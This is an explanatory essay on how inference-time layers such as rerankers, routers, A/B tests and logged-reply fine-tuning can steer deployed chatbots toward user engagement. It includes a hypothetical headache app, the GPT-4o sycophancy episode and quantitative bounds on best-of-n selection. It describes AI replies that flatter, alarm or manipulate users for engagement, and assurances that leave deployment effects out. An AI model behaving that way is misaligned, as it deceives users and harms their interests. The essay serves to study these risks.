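# Inference-time layers that optimize how users respond to AI systems

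## How can a cleanly trained model end up optimizing its users' reactions?

An inference-time layer is software around a trained language model that shapes what the user sees without changing the model itself. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.) Chat products contain many such layers, including standing instructions and memory of earlier conversations, and most have nothing to do with influencing users. Some, though, choose what to show based on how the user is likely to react. A product with a layer like that can influence its users even if nobody trained the model to do so.

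Suppose a developer trains a model to answer health questions, using doctors' grades for accuracy as the only reward. A second company licenses the model and puts it in an app. For every message, the app generates four replies with the model, uses a small second model to estimate how likely the user is to write back to each, and shows only the reply with the highest estimate.

A user asks about a headache that has lasted three days, and all four replies are accurate. One gives tension as the likely cause and ends with a short list of warning signs. Another has the same content but opens with the rare causes and closes with an offer to go through them one at a time. The doctors might well have given both replies the same grade, but many people would write back to the one that opens with rare causes, if only because it worried them. If the second model has learned this, the app shows that reply.

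*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion-chat app that used a separate model, trained on whether users kept chatting, to pick one of four drafts. This selection step did not change the chatbot's weights (the numbers that training sets).

### The parts and their names

The trained model on its own is the *base policy*. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. For a language model, it means a probability distribution over possible replies, given the conversation so far. Two replies drawn from this distribution can differ, which is why it is useful to draw four.

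The second model in the app is a *reward model*, which gives a reply a numerical score. The name comes from training, where such scores serve as the reward, but the app uses them only in the *reranker*, the component that compares finished replies and chooses among them. Engineers call drawing n replies and showing the highest-scoring one *best-of-n*. The *selection target* is whatever the score represents. In the headache case, the target is another message from the user, a form of *engagement*, meaning measured use of a product such as conversation length or return visits. The target could also be a thumbs-up or a correct answer.

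*Selection pressure* is how much a layer shifts the replies users see towards high-scoring ones. It can be larger than it looks, because a kind of reply that the base policy gives one time in ten will appear among four independent draws about one time in three.

The company that built the app is the *operator*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. One company can be both developer and operator. The *deployed system*, which the user talks to, is the base policy together with all its inference-time layers.

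### Why clean training ought to help

There are good reasons to keep user reactions out of training. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. Suppose the developer trained that assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than years of nagging. Training would then favour soothing. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she made the original request. No one has to intend this outcome, because training finds ways to raise her measured satisfaction if they exist, and changing Alice is one of them.

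The obvious way to keep a model from optimizing its users' reactions is to train it on a reward that doesn't depend on how it affects their beliefs or preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains this with a diagram in which arrows run from the system's action to everything it affects, and from there to the reward. The system has an incentive to control the user's beliefs or preferences if and only if some path from its action to the reward passes through them.

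Their toy example has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent is able to shove that person into the river. An ordinary reward maximizer shoves. Farquhar and colleagues then scored each action as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did, and the agent took the long way. (If the person fell in for some other reason, it did use the short cut. The method removes the reason to push people and leaves the agent free to respond to where they are.)

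Grading by doctors has much the same result, for a simpler reason. The doctor who grades the headache reply is not the person with the headache, so the user's state of mind doesn't affect the grade. The training therefore doesn't reward the model for worrying users, though it may reward it for fooling doctors, which is a real but separate problem.

Clean training seems useful but limited. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on simulated users' ratings, and the models learned the kind of manipulation that clean training is meant to avoid.

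### Where the argument stops

The conclusion holds for the process that set the weights. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the base policy with weights $\theta$, $x$ for the conversation so far and $y$ for a reply. Training looked for weights that make the expected grade high:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\text{accuracy}(x, y)]$$

The app does something else. It draws $y_1, \dots, y_4$ from $\pi_\theta$ and shows

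$$\arg\max_{i} \; \hat{P}(\text{user writes back} \mid x, y_i),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the reward model's estimate. The weights stay fixed throughout. But there is now a route from the reply, through the user's state of mind, to the quantity that decides what appears on the screen. The *training objective* has no such route and the *objective of the deployed system* does. A developer can therefore publish an *assurance* (a claim, with evidence, that its model behaves acceptably) that is true word for word about the training and leaves the app's behaviour open.

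*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a closely related problem. It distinguishes an incentive that is *present* from one that is *revealed* to a learner, meaning that the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and experience. For example, a news recommender might score better if its hard-to-predict readers left. The incentive to drive them away is then present, but it stays hidden from a learner whose training accounts only for the current click.

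Krueger and colleagues studied how easily a hidden incentive can begin to affect a model's behavior. In one test, a program makes two guesses per round. Both targets average zero, so zero is the best guess for each in the current round. But a guess above 0.5 on one target makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training, which reduces only the current error, did not lead the program to use this strategy. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The error measure was unchanged, but the strategy could now spread because the outer loop compared copies after many rounds, and the strategy reduces error over that period.

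Like the outer loop in that experiment, a reranker is a selection step wrapped around a well-behaved learner, but the parallel is loose. The outer loop rewrote weights, whereas a reranker can only choose among replies the base policy already produces, so its options are more limited. The experiment also kept the original performance measure, while the app's operator introduced a new one, which means the operator added the incentive directly and no hidden incentive has to emerge.

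The reranker in the headache app looks only one message ahead, so a reply that makes someone slightly more dependent on the app scores no higher for it unless it also draws an answer now. But operators choose between rerankers over a longer period. They try several versions on live users and keep the one that does best. Irvine and colleagues, for instance, followed return visits over thirty days. That comparison is also an outer loop, and a version's effects on people over the month count towards its result. With only a handful of versions to choose from, this is probably a weak force compared with a training run, but a layer whose parts look only one message ahead can still be selected for its long-term effects.

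### Intended, selected and incidental influence

"The app manipulates its users" could mean several things, and the evidence that would support each of them is different.

Influence is *intended* when something in the system plans for it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the four ingredients that definitions of manipulation draw on. It attributes intent to a system when the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how to serve some objective, regardless of whether the system has a mind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is about intended influence. It defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and it cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents pursuing hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs,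 at least in the short term, during everyday advice conversations.

The headache app contains no such plan. The base policy produces accurate replies, the reward model outputs a probability, and the reranker picks the reply with the highest of four scores. The replies that reach users still lean systematically towards whatever keeps people writing, which makes this *selected* influence.

The line between intended and selected influence is not perfectly sharp. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reviews a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that counts an action as intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better. If the score is treated as the app's goal, the app more or less meets this definition, because it showed the highest-scoring of four replies. But on that reading it intends only to get another message from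 the user, and the worry that prompts the message appears nowhere in the calculation. The two kinds of influence therefore still have to be detected differently. Someone looking for intended influence can examine a model's reasoning for signs of a plan, while finding selected influence requires comparing the replies shown with the ones discarded.

*Incidental* influence happens without any selection for it. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of persuasion and some manipulation, and they can reproduce those habits without being rewarded for it. Even aimless behaviour can influence people. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and the users' preferences drifted even when it recommended at random. They concluded that "removing the control incentive is not enough to ensure safety". Eliminating all incidental influence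 would be undesirable, however, because a good argument also changes minds, as Krueger and colleagues point out.

A rough way to tell selected from incidental influence is to ask what would happen if users reacted differently. Suppose people began closing the app whenever a reply alarmed them. Once the operator retrained its reward model on the new logs, the reranker would choose alarming replies less often. But an alarming phrase that the base policy had picked up from medical websites would still appear in the raw drafts as often as before. The two kinds of influence are also connected, because a reranker can only choose among the drafts the base policy produces, and so could not show users flattery if no draft contained it.

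Someone can still be responsible for influence that is described as "selected". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for intention when the AI may have none, including the designers' aims, the product's purpose, and foreseeable effects. An operator who sets "writes back" as the target and can see which replies do best would struggle to argue that the effects were unforeseeable.

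### When a reaction is a good guide

A reaction score isn't harmful in itself. People often come back to an app because it helped them, and a thumbs-down on a useless answer provides information that a panel of doctors may lack. When users can judge the answers they get, choosing answers by predicted reaction probably gives them better ones.

Problems start when users can't judge a reply, or can't judge it yet. Williams and colleagues list some of the reasons: people like to see their views confirmed, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and they don't see everything the system did. The preference for confirmation rewards *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest.

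*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real use. It examined conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgments handed over to the AI, or with actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

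In conversations with signs that harm had happened, approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's words or judgments in ways that weren't their own. The conversations in this second group often contained expressions of regret. This is about what one would expect if users lower their ratings only for harm they notice. The data can't settle whether they do, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

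Sharma and colleagues also tested best-of-n directly. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selection didn't change the share of disempowering replies much, although the thumbs-up data alone would have suggested a rise. Their grader was noisy, so they could have missed a modest effect, and the prompts don't resemble ordinary use. The headache app uses the same selection procedure with a different score, so the direction and size of its effect depend on that score and on the replies the base policy generates.

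A reranker is the simplest layer that can use a reaction score. An operator can also tune the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message) based on user reactions, or use a router to send each message to whichever model people rate best. The operator can also keep a memory and use it to build a *user model*, which predicts what a particular person believes and wants. A planner can then use that prediction to steer a whole conversation.

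## Where in a deployed assistant do user reactions steer what is said?

Suppose the person with the three-day headache asks ChatGPT the question on the free plan in late October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated public log of product changes, make it possible to trace most of the message's path. Other companies' assistants may work quite differently.

Before the person types anything, OpenAI has chosen which model and version serves the free plan, partly through A/B tests that give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. A router may then pass the message to another model, though OpenAI has retired most of that step. The software adds a system prompt and whatever it retrieves from memory, perhaps an earlier chat about migraines, and the model drafts a reply. A reranker could come next, but the release notes from November 2025 to October 2026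 describe none in ChatGPT.

Safety checks run, and suggested next steps may appear. An ad may also appear, though probably not in this chat, because OpenAI kept ads out of health chats when it began testing them. Some features send notifications later. The conversation also goes into a log, which OpenAI may use to improve its models if the person's settings allow.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of a failed update, gives the fullest account of the choice between versions. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, quotes what OpenAI published about its router. User reactions can influence most of these points, some much faster than others. Where a use is only inferred, the company could collect the signal and would have a reason to use it, but hasn't announced that it does.

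| Point | Reaction signal | How fast it acts | Who controls it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Per release | OpenAI | Documented by OpenAI |
| Router | Model switches, preference rates | Per message, with continuous retraining | OpenAI, with manual override by users | Documented at launch, as SemiAnalysis quotes; now mostly retired |
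| System prompt | Possibly A/B results | Per update | OpenAI; users adjust tone | Updates documented by OpenAI; signal inferred |
| Thinking time | Observed preference for faster replies | Weeks | OpenAI; paying users pick a level | Documented by OpenAI |
| Memory retrieval | Corrections, deletions, "not relevant" marks | Per reply | OpenAI and the user | Documented by OpenAI |
| Drafting | None at this step; earlier reactions act through the weights | Per reply | OpenAI | Documented by OpenAI |
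| Reranking | Predicted reaction to each draft | Per reply | Operator | Documented for the companion app of Irvine and colleagues; not for ChatGPT |
| Filtering | Usage patterns, to estimate age | Per account | OpenAI | Documented by OpenAI |
| Suggestions | Chat history; possibly clicks | Per visit | OpenAI | History documented by OpenAI; clicks inferred |
| Advertisements | Hiding or engaging with ads | Not stated | OpenAI; users can limit personalization | Documented by OpenAI |
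| Notifications | Inactivity; possibly taps | Per task | User and OpenAI | Inactivity documented by OpenAI; taps inferred |
| Logs used in training | Thumbs; choices between two replies | Per model update | OpenAI; users can opt out | Thumbs documented by OpenAI; choices reported by the press |

Later sections deal with rerankers, tuned prompts and memory. The other layers need telling here, starting with the fastest.

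### The router that learned from its users

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined a fast model, a slower "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, and a router that chose between them. According to the launch page, as SemiAnalysis quotes it, the router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

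The first two signals are user reactions, and they don't necessarily favour the better answer. Suppose someone with a hard tax question gets the slow model, loses patience and switches to the fast one. That switch counts as evidence that such questions should go to the fast model. Someone who doesn't notice that a quick answer is wrong provides no evidence for the slow model. Measured correctness could make up for this where answers can be checked, but the launch statement doesn't say how the three signals are weighted.

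A router also gives coarser control than a reranker. It chooses a model before any reply exists, so it can select the model that tends to flatter more on similar messages, but it can't pick the more flattering of two drafts.

Fortune (2025) reported around the launch that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, and that many people blamed the router for the backlash against the release. Some users suspected OpenAI of quietly sending expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model from its Free plan and its cheap Go plan, saying this was "to maximize choice".

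The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays another reason for the rollback from a WIRED report. An unnamed source said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. If that is right, OpenAI removed the router, which it had trained partly on correctness, because fewer people came back, and the removal was itself a case of selection for engagement. The claim comes secondhand from a single source, though, and cost would also explain the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

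Paying users kept the router at first, but OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March 2026 and retired it for Plus and Pro subscribers in September, except for model switches made for safety. The Business plan still has a version of it, a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking time on its own, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

In January 2026 OpenAI lowered the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2, a setting few users would notice, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In February it made another small cut "based on testing". It said such changes came from ongoing experiments to balance answer quality against speed. A change like this can alter answers without changing the model's weights, so this is a documented case of a company tuning an inference-time layer on user reactions. It is fairly benign, since people usually know when they want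 a quick answer.

### Suggestions, advertisements and notifications

In the headache app, the winning reply ended with an offer to go through the rare causes one at a time. ChatGPT often did something similar. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", giving "You'll never believe…" as an example. In May, it announced that the next default model would ask fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

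OpenAI did not say where the habit of using teasers came from. It could have come from training on user reactions or from imitating clickbait on the web. Either way, a company that cared only about getting the next message would have had little reason to remove it, unless its tests showed that teasers annoyed users enough that they left.

Other suggestions come from software around the model. Since August 2026, some paying users have seen suggestions on ChatGPT's home page based on their past conversations and connected tools. In October, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding product, that suggests the user's next message. The user can accept the suggestion with one key and edit it before sending. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a training signal for this feature, though whether users accept or ignore the suggestions would be an obvious one.

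OpenAI states publicly that since August 2026 it has ranked plugins, the add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services, by whether people keep using them after installation. Retention seems a reasonable target for a tool, because people usually stop using a calendar plugin that doesn't work. It is a less reliable measure of health advice, because people can keep consulting an adviser who is wrong about their health for much longer than they would use a broken calendar plugin.

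User reactions can affect which ads an assistant shows without changing its answers. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 for adults on the Free and Go plans, and extended them to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and to the United Kingdom in June. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and how the user responded to earlier ads, and it can also use past chats and memories if the user has enabled ad personalization. Advertisers receive only totals, such as impressions and clicks.

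OpenAI states that it generates answers independently of advertising and optimizes them for what is most helpful to the user. Even if this is true of each reply, advertising could still indirectly influence what the assistant says. A free user who writes more messages gives OpenAI more chances to show an ad, so the company has a new reason to prefer versions of the assistant that keep people talking. Whether that reason has affected any decision is unknown.

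Notifications reach people who aren't using the assistant. In June 2026, OpenAI ended Pulse, a feature that offered its Pro subscribers proactive updates, and moved that function into scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. A task that monitors something is supposed to notify the user only when there is something worth reporting. Tasks may also pause by themselves after a period of inactivity, which uses a user reaction to reduce contact. In late October, OpenAI began a test in which its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, can text Pro users in the United States unprompted with updates that may be relevant to them. Both features need a way to decide which updates are worth reporting or relevant. A system that learned this from which messages people opened would favor messages that get opened, but OpenAI hasn't announced that either feature learns this way.

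### Choosing between versions

All of these layers and the model underneath them change often. In 2025, OpenAI described how it tests a new model version. A candidate first goes through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by internal experts and safety checks. The company then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

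As with the headache app's choice between rerankers, keeping whichever version holds more users is itself a selection step, here applied to the whole deployed system. Write $v$ for a version of that system and $\hat{R}(v)$ for its measured retention, the share of users who come back. The company launches

$$\arg\max_{v} \; \hat{R}(v).$$

Testing system prompts for how well they retain users can produce a more flattering assistant even if nobody wants one. Changing one line of the prompt can affect every conversation, including in ways its author never considered, and any effect that retains users improves the test result, whether or not it was intended.

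A toy calculation gives a feel for this. Suppose each proposed update changes retention in two independent ways: by $h$, because answers become more or less helpful, and by $p$, because the assistant becomes more or less good at holding people without helping them. Let both vary around zero in a bell curve with the same spread $\sigma$, and let the company launch an update whenever $h + p > 0$. Then the average launched update has

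$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid h+p>0] = \mathbb{E}[p \mid h+p>0] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma.$$

The assistant gains helpfulness and hold on users in equal measure, but one in four launched updates makes its answers less helpful. This problem is smaller if updates differ mostly in how helpful they are, and real products may well be closer to that case.

There are also good reasons to think the total pressure is modest. Each test between two versions yields at most one bit (launch or don't), whereas training on ratings can use information from every rated reply. Engineers propose changes for reasons, and the test only determines which ones are kept, so the process differs from evolution, where the changes are random. Measurements of retention are noisy, and a company can overrule them. The pressure would grow if companies generated and tested variants automatically, and tuning a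 system prompt comes close to that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case, an A/B test failed to stop a problem that training had probably created. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the freshness of the data. It also added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once, so adding one reduces the relative influence of the others. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

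The checks before launch didn't catch this. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched because of their reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test and the new reward signal both counted users' approval in the product as evidence of quality, so the test was a poor way to check for a model that pleases people too much.

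By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt late that night, and said this quickly mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. The system prompt, an inference-time layer, was the fastest remedy available even though the problem was in the model's weights.

The training itself used user reactions, so the episode doesn't show that adding a layer makes a model trained without them sycophantic. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI said in an early assessment that each change "may have played a part" and published no comparison with the signal removed.

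### User signals after GPT-4o

Seven months later, OpenAI wanted more of the same kind of data. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a "code red" memo in which Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These included one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations of the replies. According to the article, Altman believed the company had mitigated the worst effects of this approach, which had significantly raised engagement on internal dashboards of daily active users. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* quotes the memo's public target, which was for OpenAI to be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one.

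According to the Journal's full account, OpenAI internally called the training method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a signal for training GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily on this signal did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using this signal in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

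LUPO was training on user choices, not an inference-time layer. It changed the weights, so its effects would remain even if the resulting model ran without a reranker, router or memory. The Journal's account relies on unnamed people involved in the work, but it fits what OpenAI had already published about thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its later post-mortem lists whether users like a reply alongside whether the reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

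Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up given seconds after a reply, because people have time to find out that the advice was bad. But it is still a user reaction, and an assistant can raise it just by soothing people, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice.

### From the log back to the weights

Training on ratings is the direct way for reactions to reach the weights. A less obvious way needs no ratings. Suppose the company behind the headache app logs the replies it showed and later fine-tunes the model to imitate them, on the reasonable view that these are real answers to real questions. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the app shows reply $y$ in conversation $x$, after the reranker has chosen. Fine-tuning solves

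$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

and the best possible solution is $\pi_\theta = q$. The new base policy then produces, in a single draw, what used to take four draws and a reranker.

If the app keeps its reranker, the effect compounds. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of reply 10% of the time, and the reranker picks it whenever it appears among the four drafts. Users then see it 34% of the time. A model that imitates those logs gives that kind of reply 34% of the time without the reranker, and users see it 81% of the time with the reranker. After another round of imitation and reranking, they see it 99.9% of the time. In general, the share after $k$ rounds of selection is $1 - 0.9^{4^k}$.

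Real pipelines would move more slowly than this, because a reranker doesn't always prefer the same kind of reply, and developers filter their logs and mix them with other data. But they would still move in the same direction. A developer could truthfully report that no step in training rewarded the model for users' reactions, even though the training data carried the reranker's preferences into the weights.

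Users can rate only the replies they see, so a reward model trained on their ratings has little evidence about the drafts the reranker discarded.

OpenAI has documented that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train ChatGPT. It may also train on replies that a reranker selected, but nobody has shown that it does. Users can control whether OpenAI uses their content to improve its models, and the company has said that it doesn't train its foundation models on connected medical records or on the conversations that draw on them. When the operator and the developer are separate companies, user reactions and selected replies can feed back into training only if the operator sends its logs to the developer or fine-tunes its own copy of the model.

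## How far can choosing the best of several replies change a model's behaviour?

The rise from 10% to 34% with four drafts assumed a reranker that always prefers the same kind of reply, and most rerankers will be less consistent. But best-of-n is simple enough to allow exact results about how much it changes a model's behaviour, and several of these results hold for any score, whether it predicts clicks, ratings or correctness.

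Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an API can use it, but it must generate $n$ replies for each one it shows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use extra computation on each answer.

### The distribution that selection produces

Imagine ranking every reply the base policy might give to the headache message by its score. Let $F$ be a reply's quantile in that ranking, so that a reply at $F = 0.9$ outscores 90% of what the base policy would write. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ independent draws lands below $F$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $F^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the reply that the user sees:

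$$n F^{\,n-1}.$$

Choosing the best of $n$ drafts makes a reply at quantile $F$ of the ranking $nF^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. With four drafts, the top-scoring reply becomes four times as likely and the median reply half as likely. The user sees a reply from the top quarter of the ranking 68% of the time and one from the bottom half 6% of the time.

The reranker considers only how the drafts rank, so it picks a draft with a 41% chance of getting an answer over one with a 40% chance, just as it would if the gap were forty points.

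The derivation assumes that no two replies tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the exact version for a finite set of replies in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They also show that the reply selected from $n$ candidates outscores a fresh draw from the base policy with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for four candidates.

### Divergence from the base policy

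The usual measure of how far a layer has moved a model is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For best-of-n, it is the average, over the replies users see, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection made each reply more likely. That factor is $nF^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log F$ over selected replies works out at $-1/n$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

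This comes to 0.64 for $n = 4$, 1.57 for $n = 12$ and 1.84 for $n = 16$, in natural-log units. Selection therefore typically makes the reply shown 1.9, 4.8 or 6.3 times as likely as under the base policy, respectively.

Researchers, including Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this formula for years as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with only two replies, both equally likely. Always picking the better reply produces a divergence of at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, however many drafts the model writes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every possible reply is improbable, as is normally the case for replies a few paragraphs long.

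A divergence of 0.64 is small, but a chat product selects again at every turn. By the chain rule for KL, the divergence between two distributions over whole conversations is the sum of the average divergences at each turn. The user's messages add nothing to the sum, because the same user would respond to the same conversation in the same way whichever system produced it. Twenty turns with four drafts each can therefore add up to 12.7. To reach that divergence with a single choice, a system would have to generate about 900,000 complete conversations and keep the best one.

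That comparison slightly overstates the reranker's effect. Choosing the best of 900,000 conversations would optimize how the conversation ends, whereas a reranker that looks one message ahead makes twenty small changes that need not lead toward any particular outcome. Those changes do add up when it keeps choosing the same sort of reply. Selection can also be repeated within a single reply. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing among continuations block by block generally reaches a similar balance of score and divergence to choosing among whole replies, with about a tenth as many drafts.

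### The gain in score and the gain in effect

Divergence measures how much the replies change, but not whether the change matters to anyone. If the scores of drafts for a given message follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of twelve 1.63 and the best of twenty 1.87. Going from four drafts to twenty means generating five times as many, but raises the average best score by only 0.84 standard deviations.

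No method could raise the reward much more than best-of-n does without moving the model further from the base policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that a policy within divergence $K$ of the base policy can raise a normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At the divergence produced by choosing the best of four drafts, this limit is 1.13 standard deviations, and best-of-n raises the reward by 1.03.

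The score is only a prediction, though. Gao and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the score $S$ equals the real effect $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ and both follow bell curves. Selection then picks out lucky noise along with real effect, in proportion to their variances. If $a_n$ is the gain in score measured in standard deviations (1.03 for four drafts), the expected gain in real effect is

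$$a_n \, \sigma_S \cdot \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2} = \rho \, a_n \, \sigma_X,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and effect. With a correlation of 0.3, the best of twelve drafts has a real effect about half a standard deviation above average. Doubling the correlation would double that, which is more than an operator gains by going from four drafts to twenty.

Both $\rho$ and $\sigma_X$ must refer to drafts that answer *the same message*. A reward model may have learned that people who ask about headaches write back more often than people who ask about opening hours. Its predictions could then correlate well with behaviour across the whole log and still be useless for choosing among four replies about a headache. Only experiments on people can establish how large $\rho$ is for a target such as persuasion.

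### Rare replies

Selection has its largest effect at the top of the ranking, and a modest average gain can hide a big change there. Suppose the base policy gives a certain kind of reply with probability $p$. Each draft avoids it with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ drafts avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Since the user can see that kind of reply only if at least one draft contains it,

$$P(\text{shown}) \le 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

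For small $p$, this is roughly $np$. With sixteen drafts, a kind of reply that the base policy gives 1% of the time can reach users 15% of the time.

| Drafts | Divergence, at most | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Share of a 1% reply, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.63 | 11.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 14.9% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 18.2% |

The share reaches the maximum only if the reranker always ranks that kind of reply first. If the score is unrelated to it, the share stays at 1%. If the reranker always ranks it last, users see it only when every draft is of that kind, which has probability $p^n$. The same procedure can therefore be a good filter. With four drafts and a reliable safety score, a fault that appears in 30% of drafts would appear in less than 1% of replies.

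A small increase per reply can become a large one over a conversation. Suppose the base policy produces a certain kind of reply 1% of the time and the turns are independent. A user who sends twenty messages then has an 18% chance of getting at least one such reply. If a reranker always prefers that kind of reply, the chance rises to 55% with four drafts per message and 96% with sixteen. A developer who tests the model without the reranker would measure only the 1% rate, which matters for the safety claims discussed in a later section.

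The bound also shows where selection stops working. If $p$ is zero, no number of drafts helps, and if $p$ is one in a million, an even chance of seeing that reply takes about 700,000 drafts. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, name this dependence on what the base model can generate as one of two main weaknesses of selection methods. (The other is their reliance on imperfect scores.)

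Selection also does little when the drafts are nearly alike, because $\sigma_X$ is then close to zero. Four answers to "what is the boiling point of water?" will barely differ, but four replies to someone describing a quarrel with their sister may differ a lot in whose side they take. A lack of variety might partly explain why Sharma and colleagues saw so little change when they selected among 32 replies from Claude, although a score unrelated to disempowerment would have had the same result.

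### Reinforcement learning on the same score

An operator with access to the weights could train the model on the score instead. The standard objective rewards a high score and subtracts a penalty for divergence from the base policy. If $r(x,y)$ is the score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

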